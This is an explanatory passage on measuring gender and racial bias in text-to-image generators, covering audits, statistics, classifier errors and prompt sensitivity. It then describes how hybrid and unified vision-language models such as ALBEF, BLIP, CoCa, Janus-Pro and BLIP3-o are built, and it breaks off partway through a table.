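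Rewriting a prompt can introduce a bias or hide one. Suppose a generator draws women for 10% of "a doctor" prompts, and a product adds the word "female" to 40% of them. If the generator always follows the added word, women will appear in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46% of the product's pictures. Someone who tests the downloaded weights will still find 10%. An audit of a product should therefore record the rewritten prompt whenever the service returns it, and otherwise attribute the result to the whole product.

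## How is social bias measured in generated images?

A text-to-image generator produces a different image for each random seed, so researchers measure its social bias across many images. The usual audit has four steps.

1. Write neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", that don't mention gender, race or age.
2. Generate many pictures for each prompt, with different seeds.
3. Run a demographic classifier on every picture and count the apparent members of each group.
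4. Compare the counts with a reference, usually equal shares or labour statistics.

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early audit. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports that the audit covered 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the pictures from Stable Diffusion and other generators. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists 146 prompts with 30 pictures each. With 30 pictures, chance alone can shift a group's share of the pictures for one occupation by up to 18 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the figure for any single occupation.

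The Text-to-Image Association Test (T2IAT), also from 2023, adapts the association test for embeddings and needs no demographic classifier. To test whether a generator links science with men and art with women, researchers generate pictures from a neutral prompt about each subject and from versions of that prompt that name a man or a woman. Each neutral picture's score is the mean cosine similarity of its embedding to those of the "man" pictures, minus the same mean for the "woman" pictures. The test result is the average score for science minus the average for art. As Balestri (2026) notes in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, T2IAT detected well-known human biases in Stable Diffusion, including an association between lighter skin and pleasantness. But the embeddings come from a separate model such as CLIP, so that model's associations affect the score. Most later audits count people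 instead of measuring associations.

### Ninety men in a hundred pictures

Suppose a generator draws 100 pictures for a prompt, and the classifier labels 90 people as men and 10 as women. Entropy measures how evenly the groups appear, and for two groups it runs from 0 to 1 bit:

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Ninety women and ten men would also give 0.47, so entropy doesn't show which group dominates.

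Other measures, such as total variation distance from the reference shares, put the same result on different scales. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses (1 + cosine)/2, where cosine is the cosine similarity between the lists of observed and reference shares. The table uses equal shares as the reference.

| Men in 100 pictures | Entropy | Total variation distance | BiasIG formula, out of 100 |
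|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 bit | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | 0.47 bits | 0.40 | 89 |
| 100 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 85 |

A generator that draws only men still scores 85 under the BiasIG formula, because shares can't be negative, which keeps the cosine from falling far. The eight generators that Luo and colleagues tested scored between 82 and 89, averaged over sex, race and age, but even scores this high can come from very uneven pictures.

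If 90 of 100 generated pictures show men, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.059, or about ±6 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many pictures. This margin covers only random variation between seeds, not the effects of prompt wording or classifier mistakes.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of men as women and 5% of women as men. If the true share of men is p, it will report

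0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.90

which gives p = 0.85/0.90, or 94%. The classifier makes the generator look fairer than it is, because there are far more men to mislabel than women. The corrected entropy is 0.31 bits. The sampling error also grows, to about ±6.5 points, and the top of that range passes 100%, which means the simple formula is too crude for shares this extreme.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the general correction. If the classifier reports a share p̂ of men, labels a share a of real men correctly and mislabels a share f of women as men, then

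p = (p̂ − f)/(a − f)

To test the correction, people labeled about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures by hand. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the share of women was 18.6% by the hand labels and 20.3% by CLIP's labels, even though CLIP's average accuracy was 98.7%. Across four such prompts, the correction reduced the average relative error from 5.75% to 0.44%.

Weaker classifiers can change the conclusion. On StyleGAN2, an older face generator that takes no prompt, one classifier recognised 80% of women and 92% of men. It estimated that 53% of the faces were women, close to balance, when the hand labels gave 64%. The smallest measurement error Teo and colleagues found in a comparable set-up was 5%, which they point out is larger than the fairness gains of 0.3% to 2.4% reported in several earlier papers.

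### Equal shares or the real workforce?

If those 90 men and 10 women were firefighters, the generator's output would be 40 percentage points from equal shares but only 2 points from the US firefighting workforce, which is 92% male. If they were scientists, it would still be 40 points from equal shares, but also 38 points from the US scientific workforce, which is 48% female.

Comparing generated images with labour statistics shows whether a generator exaggerates an existing imbalance, while comparing them with equal shares shows whether it depicts one group more often than another. A generator that matches the workforce exactly can still reinforce a stereotype. Mucher and colleagues give the example of American lawyers, 5% of whom are Black. They leave it to each school or company to decide whether images should reproduce that share.

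The result also depends on which country's labour statistics are used for comparison. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used five generators to make 21,140 pictures of people in 151 occupations, with English and German prompts. Three of the generators produced more than 55% men in both languages. With English prompts, 86% of the people in construction and maintenance jobs were men, as were 74% in technical and engineering jobs. An earlier study had found that generators exaggerate the imbalances in US labour statistics. *BAFIS* found no such exaggeration relative to German statistics, and in technical jobs all but one generator produced a smaller share of men than the German workforce has. The study's occupations could be matched to the official categories only roughly.

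Even within one country, the reference figure can be doubtful. Gupta and Brown used 48% women for "scientist", but that figure is an average across fields that range from physics (about 20%) to psychology (about 75%). For "cleaner" they used 46%, a compromise between janitors (29%) and housekeepers (89%).

One study compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. Each model generated 2,000 pictures, with five prompts per occupation and 20 pictures per prompt. DeepFace, an open face-analysis library, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even for the historically female occupations, it labelled 57.6% as men.

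| Model | Share of men | Average distance from 50%, by occupation | Women compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

SDXL did worst on all three measures. Stable Diffusion 3 generates fewer men overall than version 1.5 and comes closer to the workforce's gender split, but its typical occupation is no closer to an even split, so whether it is fairer depends on the measure. The share of men among teachers and social workers fell to 45%, from at least 71% in the earlier models, while among pilots it rose to 98%. Comparing the images with the workforce adds little information beyond the overall share here, because women hold about half the jobs on average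 across these 20 occupations, and positive and negative gaps cancel.

The audit also ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, although SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 are meant for larger images. Some of the differences between model generations may therefore come from the settings, but the overall male majority is too large for the settings to explain.

### Neutral prompts that aren't interchangeable

Balestri prompted two commercial generators with "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone" rather than occupations, adding only the word "photorealistic". Each generator produced 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in all. The table gives the percentage of pictures that DeepFace labelled as women.

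| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| a person | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| an individual | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| someone | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

The two products have opposite gender defaults, and GPT Image 1.5 switches from almost all men to mostly women when "someone" replaces "a human being" in the prompt. Pooling the images obscures these differences because the combined set is 61.5% women and looks nearly balanced, with an entropy of 0.96 bits. An audit should therefore compute its measures for each model and prompt before averaging them.

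Stable Diffusion was just as sensitive to prompt wording in the study by Teo and colleagues. They labeled the images by hand and found that 22.6% showed women when the prompt was "one person", compared with 54.8% for "a person". The language of the prompt can matter too. Klassert and colleagues found that the share of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones.

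Gupta and Brown conclude that Stable Diffusion has become more sensitive to prompt wording, because the standard deviation of the male share across their five prompts rose from 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3. But they had only 20 pictures per prompt. If the true share were 50% for every prompt, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the trend is uncertain.

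### Measuring race with jobs, places and surnames

DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in Balestri's pictures as white, for both Gemini and GPT. Measuring racial categories doesn't replace measuring skin tone, which gave a somewhat different result. Gemini's pictures had darker skin on average than GPT's, even though DeepFace labelled 38 of the people in GPT's pictures as Black and none of the 1,600 in Gemini's. Makeup may explain part of this, because the generators often gave women blush, which affects the measured colour.

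Mucher and colleagues studied how the racial shares in generated pictures vary when the prompt only hints at race. They took the idea from US anti-discrimination law, where a lender's refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods can be evidence of racial discrimination. Their prompts asked for a person with a certain job, from a certain place or with a certain surname. They used 50 prompts of each kind, and each of three generators made 100 pictures per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the apparent race of the person in each picture, and the researchers compared the shares with US census data for that job, place or name. The table gives the average total variation distance from the census, where 0 is a perfect match.

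| Generator | Jobs | Places | Surnames | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

Because of chance, even a perfectly accurate generator would score above 0. By a rough calculation, its distance would be about 0.06 with 100 pictures and racial shares like those of the US population. The measured distances are well above that.

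Models that are about equally far from the census overall can make different errors. Imagen 4 Fast generated too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, and Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images as showing Black people. Flux Schnell had almost the same overall distance from the census, but its shortage of Black people was less extreme. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, yet it had the widest range of skin tones. It also generated many more Asian people than the US data would predict, though this error would be smaller if the images were compared with the world's population.

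Mucher and colleagues also measured how alike the generated faces were, which counting can't show, by computing cosine similarities between face embeddings. People with darker skin looked more alike than people with lighter skin. In Imagen 4 Fast, the average similarity was 0.405 for the darkest group and 0.183 for the next darkest, though the darkest group contained only 40 pictures.

The racial labels are less certain than the gender labels. On 300 pictures, two human raters reached a kappa of 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their average kappa with Gemini was 0.715. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three fell to 0.463, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" where the humans chose "white". The findings about Black people therefore seem more reliable than those about Hispanic people.

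### How the people look and what they do

A generator could draw equal numbers of every group and still depict the groups differently. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. Most of their prompts combined one of 14 racial or national labels with a sex and one of eight occupations, and none mentioned attractiveness. They used three automated attractiveness scores to compare 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs. They also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7.

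Photographs got an average rating of 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures did significantly better, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Faces from prompts with "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" ranked in the bottom three on every automated measure, although the top-ranked group varied by measure.

Between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, the gap between generated faces and photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the automated scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. An audit using only automated scores would have found an improvement that people didn't see. Alvero and colleagues suspect that scores trained on real photographs don't capture what makes newer synthetic faces appealing.

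In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that specify the person's gender, where counting the men and women in the images cannot reveal gender bias. They used four open generators to create pairs of images for 20 occupations. Each pair shared a seed, and its prompts differed only in "man" or "woman". A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether the person was performing a task.

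Men more often did the work, and women more often posed or smiled at the camera. To separate the effect of the job from the way a generator draws women in general, the researchers subtracted the gap for prompts without a job:

role-specific gap = gap with the job named − gap with no job named

The difference in activity appeared when the prompt named a job but not in plain portraits. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. All four generators showed these tendencies, but the occupations where they were strongest differed. Rank correlations between generators were only 0.04 to 0.45, so one generator's result for an occupation does little to predict another's.

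The study also shows that a signed average can hide bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Fair Diffusion, a debiasing method, reduced the overall score for Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 0.42 to 0.02, but the sum of the absolute role-specific gaps rose to 129% of its original value. The method had reversed some stereotypes instead of removing them.

### Are the automatic judges biased too?

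Nearly every measurement so far depends on a model that labels or scores the pictures, and such models are themselves biased. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this with a benchmark called ProtoBias. Each test has a prompt and two pictures. One follows the prompt but shows a less typical example, and the other shows a more typical example but gets one detail wrong.

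In the demographic part, for instance, a prompt describes an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. The wrong picture shows someone from a group that stereotypes link more closely with the description, but gets a detail of the prompt wrong, such as the number of books. The human majority chose the correct picture 86% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5 and 28% for CLIPScore, which rates a picture by its CLIP similarity to the prompt.

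CLIPScore's 28% is the more damaging result, because a judge that missed the detail and had no preference between the people would be right about half the time. CLIPScore must therefore favour the wrong picture, whereas GPT-5's result could come mostly from missed details. The benchmark also counts ties as failures, which lowers the accuracy of any judge that often gives both pictures the same score.

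ProtoBias tests methods for scoring how well a picture fits its prompt, not classifiers of apparent gender or race, so it isn't direct evidence against the head counts. It matters most for developers who use CLIPScore to filter training data or choose between versions of a generator, because they may be favoring stereotyped pictures without knowing it.

For head counts, researchers can measure the judge's errors directly. Luo and colleagues had ten annotators label 1,000 generated pictures and compared several models with them:

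| Judge | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned on FairFace | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

If CLIP's errors were equally common for men and women, an audit that relied on it would report about 87% men even if the generator drew only men. But CLIP was 98.7% accurate on gender in the study by Teo and colleagues, which used close-up faces. Accuracy depends on the pictures as well as the classifier, so auditors need to check it on a sample of their own pictures that is large enough to estimate it precisely. Gupta and Brown found that DeepFace agreed with a reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86% to 99%.

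Judgements about pose or attractiveness have no simple error rate, but controls can help test whether the scoring itself is biased. Chakraborty and colleagues edited pictures of men into pictures of women while keeping the pose and setting. If their judge rated the same pose differently on a woman, these pairs would also show a gap, but they scored 0.02 or lower, compared with 0.42 to 0.83 for ordinary pairs. Alvero and colleagues also applied their attractiveness scores to photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations in generated pictures and 0.23 in photographs, so a constant bias in the scoring model can't explain the whole gap in generated pictures.

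These controls address much of the objection. Automatic judges are biased, and small differences between generators may be artefacts, but a judge with a 5% error rate cannot make a balanced set of pictures appear to be 90% men.

### What open weights add

When developers release a generator's weights, researchers can look for the stage at which a bias enters. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral prompts with versions that name a man or a woman, in the text embedding, the denoising process and the finished picture. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the neutral prompts were closer to the masculine ones in both the text embedding and the denoising process. The study concludes that gender bias starts in the text embedding and persists from there. The similarities fit that explanation but don't prove it, since the denoising network could have produced the same bias from an unbiased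 embedding. A stronger test would be to change the embedding and check whether the people in the pictures change.

*Generated Bias* (2024) also proposes separate measures for different stages of a generator. It describes its measure for the diffusion stage as only a high-level view of a complicated process.

Cross-attention maps show where in the picture each word has an effect. Averaging a U-Net's attention weights for "nurse" over layers and steps gives a heat map for that word, and a researcher can check whether it overlaps with the map for a gender word. BiasMap, which shares some authors with *Strike a POSE*, uses such maps to find hidden demographic associations. Of the four generators in that study, it worked only on Stable Diffusion 2.0, because it needs a U-Net's cross-attention. The maps also show only where a word had an effect, so an overlap doesn't prove that "nurse" determined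 the person's gender.

Researchers can also look for a gender direction in the denoising network's internal features. They record the features at one layer and denoising step for prompts that name women and prompts that name men, then subtract one group's average from the other's. Projecting the features for "a doctor" onto this direction shows whether they are closer to the features for women or for men before the image is finished. To test whether the direction affects the image, researchers can add it to the features and compare the result with that of adding a random direction of the same size, as with image-to-text models. Chakraborty and colleagues list several debiasing methods that work on internal features.

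Open weights also make it possible to trace when gender becomes fixed. At any step, the network's output implies an estimate of the finished latent. With rectified flow, where z_t is the noisy latent at time t and v̂ the estimated velocity, it is

ẑ = z_t − t v̂

Decoding ẑ gives a preview of the picture, blurred at first and sharper later. Chakraborty and colleagues did this for their pairs of men and women. About 80% of the final difference in layout appeared within the first 10% to 20% of steps, and the requested gender became recognisable around the same time. In PixArt-Σ it formed later.

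A preview only shows when gender becomes visible, so the study also switched the prompt partway through generation, using "man" for the early steps and "woman" for the rest. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, the finished picture showed a woman in only 50% to 81% of cases, which suggests that the early steps had often already determined the gender.

All these prompts named a gender. The network might settle on a gender earlier or later with a neutral prompt such as "a doctor", so the experiment would be worth repeating with one. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) also found that bias appears early, but in a toy dataset of digits where the bias was the background colour. The colour may still have been undecided at the very highest noise levels, and both digit and colour were visible by the lowest levels. The timing may be specific to that dataset, according to the paper.

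### What a product audit can't attribute to the model

Balestri treated Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 as black boxes, the only option for an outsider. He found that, with default settings in late January 2026, one product mostly drew women and the other mostly men, but this kind of audit can't explain why. The cause could be the training data, later tuning towards pictures that users like, the guidance setting, a hidden rewrite of the prompt or a filter that discards some pictures. The sudden change with "someone" could come from the image model or from a language model that expands the prompt.

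Alvero and colleagues note that they can't tell from comparing releases which change affected the generated faces, because new versions differ in training data, preference tuning, filtering and architecture all at once. Comparing a product with open weights from the same developer helps only if both are the same model with the same settings.

Testing the product itself is the right way to learn what images users will get, but a developer who wants to fix a bias also needs to know its cause. If the skew comes from the product rewriting users' prompts, retraining the image model would be wasted effort. The developer can check this by running the same prompts and seeds with the rewriting switched off.

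## What makes a model a hybrid, and how are hybrids built?

Hybrid models are either mixed-objective models, which train on several losses at once, or unified models, which both interpret and generate images. Papers use "unified" for both kinds. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for "unified" understanding and generation, but that model generates only text, so it is a mixed-objective model. Janus-Pro is a unified model because it also generates images.

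### Fusion encoders

CLIP processes an image and a text separately and compares them only at the end, which isn't enough for some tasks. In *ViLT*, Kim, Son and Kim (2021) trained a small classifier on CLIP's image and text vectors for NLVR2, a benchmark where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The classifier was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

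Their own model, ViLT, is a fusion encoder. It processes an image-text pair in four steps.

1. It cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a single learned matrix turns each patch into 768 numbers. An image of 384 by 640 pixels gives 240 patches.
2. It adds a vector to each token that marks it as text or image, and joins all the tokens in one sequence.
3. Twelve transformer layers process the sequence, so words and patches exchange information from the first layer on.
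4. A final learned layer turns the vector at the first position into one list of numbers, p, which represents the whole pair.

ViLT trains mainly on two losses. For the matching loss, the researchers replace the image with a different one half of the time, and the model predicts from p whether the image and text belong together. For the masked-word loss, they hide 15% of the words, and the model predicts them from the image and the remaining words.

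ViLT hides whole words during training because a partly hidden word is too easy to guess. It splits "giraffe" into "gi", "raf" and "fe", and if only "raf" were hidden, the model could fill it in without using the picture. Social stereotypes can be a similar shortcut. If the hidden word is "she" and the caption mentions a nurse, the model can lower its loss without using the picture by learning that nurses are usually women.

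The vector p exists only for a pair, which is why a fusion encoder can't reuse stored image embeddings as CLIP can.

### Aligning before fusing

Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, put a fusion encoder on top of two separate encoders. Their model, ALBEF, has a 12-layer image encoder, a 6-layer text encoder and a 6-layer fusion encoder, which combines the outputs of the other two through cross-attention. The combined loss is

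L = L_contrastive + L_matching + L_masked

ALBEF's contrastive loss compares the outputs of the image and text encoders, each projected to 256 numbers. Its matching and masked-word losses use the output of the fusion encoder. ALBEF therefore gives two scores for the same image and text: a similarity computed before fusion and a match probability computed after it.

ALBEF also uses the similarities computed for the contrastive loss to choose mismatched captions for the matching loss, picking captions more often when they are similar to the image. A photograph of a woman in scrubs is easy to tell apart from "a red bus", so the model learns little from that pair. If "a doctor talks to a patient" has a similarity of 0.30 with the photograph and "a red bus" has 0.12, then at a temperature of 0.07 the caption about the doctor is exp(0.18/0.07) ≈ 13 times as likely to be picked. The matching loss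 therefore trains the model more on fine distinctions, such as which of two similar captions fits an image.

ALBEF also learns partly from its own predictions. Web captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so a slowly updated copy of the model predicts other words and captions that might fit. These predictions get a weight of 0.4 in the contrastive and masked-word losses. In one published example, they included "young woman", which the original caption didn't mention. This makes training less dependent on poor captions, but the model's predictions about age and gender can become part of its training targets.

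### Adding a captioning loss

ALBEF can fill in missing words but isn't designed to write captions. BLIP replaces the masked-word loss with a captioning loss, the same next-token loss that LLaVA uses. Its text transformer encodes text alone for the contrastive loss, encodes text together with the image for the matching loss, and generates text from the image for the captioning loss. Each training pair passes through the image encoder once and the text transformer three times.

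BLIP's text encoder and decoder share all their weights except those of the self-attention layers, in which text tokens exchange information with one another. These layers are separate because the encoder can use the words that follow a given word, while the decoder has to generate each word without them. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, sharing these layers too lowered a standard caption score from 127.8 to 125.9. Sharing no weights raised the number of parameters from 252 million to 361 million without improving the score (127.4). Because captioning and matching train many of the same weights, a stereotype that BLIP learns from writing captions could also affect its matching scores.

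BLIP also generated some of its own training captions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model to generate captions and another to reject text that didn't match the image. For a web photograph captioned "from bridge near my house", the first copy generated "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". Both copies were fine-tuned on COCO, so the habits of COCO's annotators in describing men and women may have spread to the captions for a much larger set of web images.

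Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, dropped the matching loss and gave captioning twice the weight of the contrastive loss:

L = 1 × L_contrastive + 2 × L_captioning

CoCa has an image encoder and a text decoder, and uses the decoder for both losses. The first half of the decoder processes only text and produces the text embedding for the contrastive loss. The second half adds information from the image through cross-attention and predicts the caption. Yu and colleagues compared the losses on a small version of the model:

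| Training loss | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy | Score on questions about images | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 70.7% | 59.2 | 1 |
| Captioning only | Not available | 68.9 | 1.17 |
| Both | 71.6% | 69.0 | 1.18 |

The second loss gives the model a similarity score, which a model trained only on captions doesn't have. Training with both losses takes almost no more computation than training on captioning alone, because the decoder computes both in one pass. The second loss barely improves the model's answers to questions.

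That score and the captions depend on different summaries of the image. CoCa condenses the image to 256 vectors for the decoder, then condenses those to a single vector for the contrastive loss. A detail missing from the single vector may still appear in a caption.

BLIP-2's first stage uses the same three losses as BLIP but trains only the Q-Former. According to Vo, BLIP ties its vision and language parameters together so tightly that switching to a new language model takes substantial retraining, which BLIP-2's frozen networks avoid.

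Li and colleagues control the three tasks in BLIP-2 by changing which tokens can exchange information. For the contrastive loss, the 32 queries and the text can't attend to each other. For captioning, each word can attend to all the queries and the words before it. For matching, all the queries and words can attend to each other. BLIP-2 also computes similarity differently from CLIP. It compares the text with each of the 32 query outputs and keeps the highest score, so "nurse" and "doctor" may be scored against different vectors for the same photograph.

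The table lists which parts each loss trains. A loss on one part's output also trains the parts that supply that part's input, unless they are frozen.

| Model | Contrastive loss | Matching loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | None | Whole transformer | Masked words: whole transformer |
| ALBEF | Image and text encoders | All three encoders | Masked words: all three encoders |
| BLIP | Image and text encoders | Image encoder, text encoder with cross-attention | Captions: image encoder and text decoder |
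| CoCa | Image encoder, first half of decoder | None | Captions: image encoder and whole decoder |
| BLIP-2, first stage | Q-Former | Q-Former | Captions: Q-Former |

### Four designs for unified models

All the unified models discussed here generate text one token at a time. They differ in how they generate images.

The simplest design turns images into tokens and trains one autoregressive transformer on both text and image tokens. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes Chameleon and Emu3 as models of this kind. Janus-Pro also generates images as tokens but uses a separate encoder for the images it interprets. All three use the ordinary next-token loss. Janus, Janus-Pro's predecessor, computes this loss on the text when interpreting an image and on the image tokens when generating one.

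Transfusion keeps the next-token loss for text but uses diffusion for images within the same transformer. Its loss has the form

L = L_next-token + λ L_diffusion

where λ sets the weight of the image loss. BAGEL also combines the two methods, but has separate transformer weights for interpreting and generating. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, explain that the two sets of weights work in parallel, and that tokens from both tasks meet in the attention step. BAGEL is therefore one transformer only in a loose sense.

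Show-o is trained to predict image tokens that have been hidden, much as ViLT is trained to predict hidden words. To generate a picture, it starts with every image token hidden and fills in many of them at each step. This takes far fewer steps than predicting hundreds of tokens one after another.

In the fourth design, a language model processes the prompt and passes its hidden states to a separate diffusion network, which generates the image. BLIP3-o and UniWorld-V1 use this design. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Janus* that such a system isn't truly unified, because the language model can't generate an image itself and the diffusion network is an external tool.

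| Design | How it generates images | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One autoregressive transformer | One image token at a time | Chameleon, Emu3, Janus-Pro |
| One transformer with diffusion | By removing noise over many steps | Transfusion, BAGEL |
| One transformer with masked image tokens | Many hidden tokens at each step | Show-o |
| Language model with a separate diffusion decoder | By passing hidden states to the decoder | BLIP3-o, UniWorld-V1 |

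### One photograph and one prompt through Janus-Pro

A user might give Janus-Pro a photograph of a woman in a white coat and ask what her job is. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of the model involved in answering.

1. The model scales the photograph to fit 384 by 384 pixels and pads the rest with grey.
2. A SigLIP encoder turns it into 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.
3. A two-layer network, the understanding adaptor, maps each vector to the 4,096 numbers that the 7-billion-parameter language model takes as input.
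4. The language model processes these vectors with the question and generates the answer from a vocabulary of about 100,000 text tokens.

If the user instead asks for a picture of a doctor, the SigLIP encoder does nothing.

1. The language model processes the words of the prompt.
2. A separate output layer, the image head, gives a probability to each of 16,384 image tokens, and the model picks one.
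3. The generation adaptor, another two-layer network, maps that token's embedding back to the language model's input, and the model predicts the next token.
4. After 576 tokens, an image decoder turns the whole sequence into a picture of 384 by 384 pixels.

The two tasks share the language model, including its word embeddings, but use different image encoders, adaptors and output layers. An association between "doctor" and men could therefore be in the shared weights and affect both tasks, or in the image output layer and affect only generated images.

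The training data for the two tasks also differ. For image generation, Chen, Wu and colleagues added about 72 million synthetic pictures to Janus-Pro's training data, making the mix half real and half synthetic. This made training faster and the generated pictures more stable. But if the synthetic pictures show mostly male doctors, Janus-Pro can learn that skew, even if its real photographs and text are balanced.

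The SigLIP encoder also differs slightly from the original because Chen, Wu and colleagues trained it along with the rest of the model in the last stage. Earlier bias measurements of SigLIP may therefore not apply to it.

### The same tasks in BLIP3-o

*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a CLIP encoder to process the photograph. The language model then takes the encoder's output and the question and writes the answer, as in LLaVA.

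Generating the picture of a doctor takes more steps.

1. The language model processes the prompt followed by a set of learned queries, which collect the information needed for the picture.
2. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and, guided by the query outputs, produces 64 vectors that resemble CLIP's description of an image.
3. A second diffusion network turns these 64 vectors into pixels.

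| Part | Janus-Pro | BLIP3-o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both tasks | Both tasks |
| Image encoder for photographs | SigLIP, for interpreting only | CLIP, for interpreting and as the training target for generation |
| Text output | Text head | Text head |
| Image output | Image head and image decoder | Diffusion transformer and diffusion decoder |

CLIP therefore has two roles in BLIP3-o. During training, it supplied the vectors that the diffusion transformer was trained to reproduce, but it doesn't run when the model generates a picture from a prompt. Associations in CLIP's image embeddings could still influence the pictures through those training vectors.

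The first diffusion step is there because of a problem with a simpler method. The researchers also tried training the query outputs Q to match CLIP's vectors X directly, with the loss

‖X − WQ‖²

where W is a learned matrix. As with any squared-error loss, the best answer is an average, here of all the suitable vectors, so repeated runs with one prompt gave nearly identical pictures. If half the training pictures of doctors showed women, such a model could still settle on one kind of doctor and produce it in every picture. With flow matching, different noise leads to different vectors, so the pictures can vary.

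Chen, Xu and colleagues first trained the model to interpret images, then froze the language model while they trained image generation. Freezing it preserves the model's ability to interpret images and means that learning to generate images cannot have changed its text answers. In Janus-Pro, by contrast, training on both tasks adjusts the same language model.

### Why use two visual encoders?

Interpreting an image mostly requires knowing what is in it, while generating one requires exact textures, edges and positions. Wu and colleagues argue that one encoder can't do both well, and that earlier unified models interpreted images poorly because their shared encoder was a compromise between the two tasks. Their model, Janus, therefore uses SigLIP to interpret images and a separate image tokenizer to generate them.

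Chameleon, which uses one tokenizer for both, scores 8.3 on MM-Vet, the benchmark of open-ended questions. Janus-Pro, whose language model is about the same size, scores 50.0. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because the models also differ in their language models and training data.

Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, tested more directly what the two kinds of encoding contain. They used 2,084 pairs of images that differed in one detail, such as an object, an attribute, a count or the relation between two things. In each of six unified models, including Janus-Pro, BLIP3-o and BAGEL, they measured how much the detail changed the vectors used for interpreting and those used for generating. They compared each change with the change caused by a control edit, which altered the pixels of the same region by the same amount.

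The vectors used for generation were more sensitive to the detail in all 24 combinations of model and type of change. Cutting the images into blocks and shuffling the blocks reduced this advantage in every case, which suggests that these vectors encode where things are. The advantage was smallest for counting.

This fits the explanation that encoders for interpreting discard fine detail, but it also shows a drawback of keeping interpretation and generation separate. The model has the missing detail on its generation side but doesn't use it to answer questions. When Ru and colleagues passed this detail to the part that answers questions, accuracy was higher in all 15 tests than for models fine-tuned on the same data without it. The average gain was 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

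Unified models can also work without two separate encoders. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that generating CLIP's vectors gave better pictures and faster training than generating the output of an ordinary autoencoder. CLIP's vectors lack fine detail, but the diffusion decoder can fill it in. SenseNova-U1, a model from 2026, uses no separately pretrained encoders and works directly on pixels. Using two encoders looks like a practical choice that lets developers reuse good existing parts.

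### The gap between interpreting and generating

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a unified model can give the same answer as text and as a picture. Its test set, GapEval, has 646 questions that a model can answer either way. One question shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. The model can write "two ducks and three birds" or generate the picture. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample of 200.

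The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the four types of question.

| Model | World knowledge, text | World knowledge, image | Reasoning, text | Reasoning, image |
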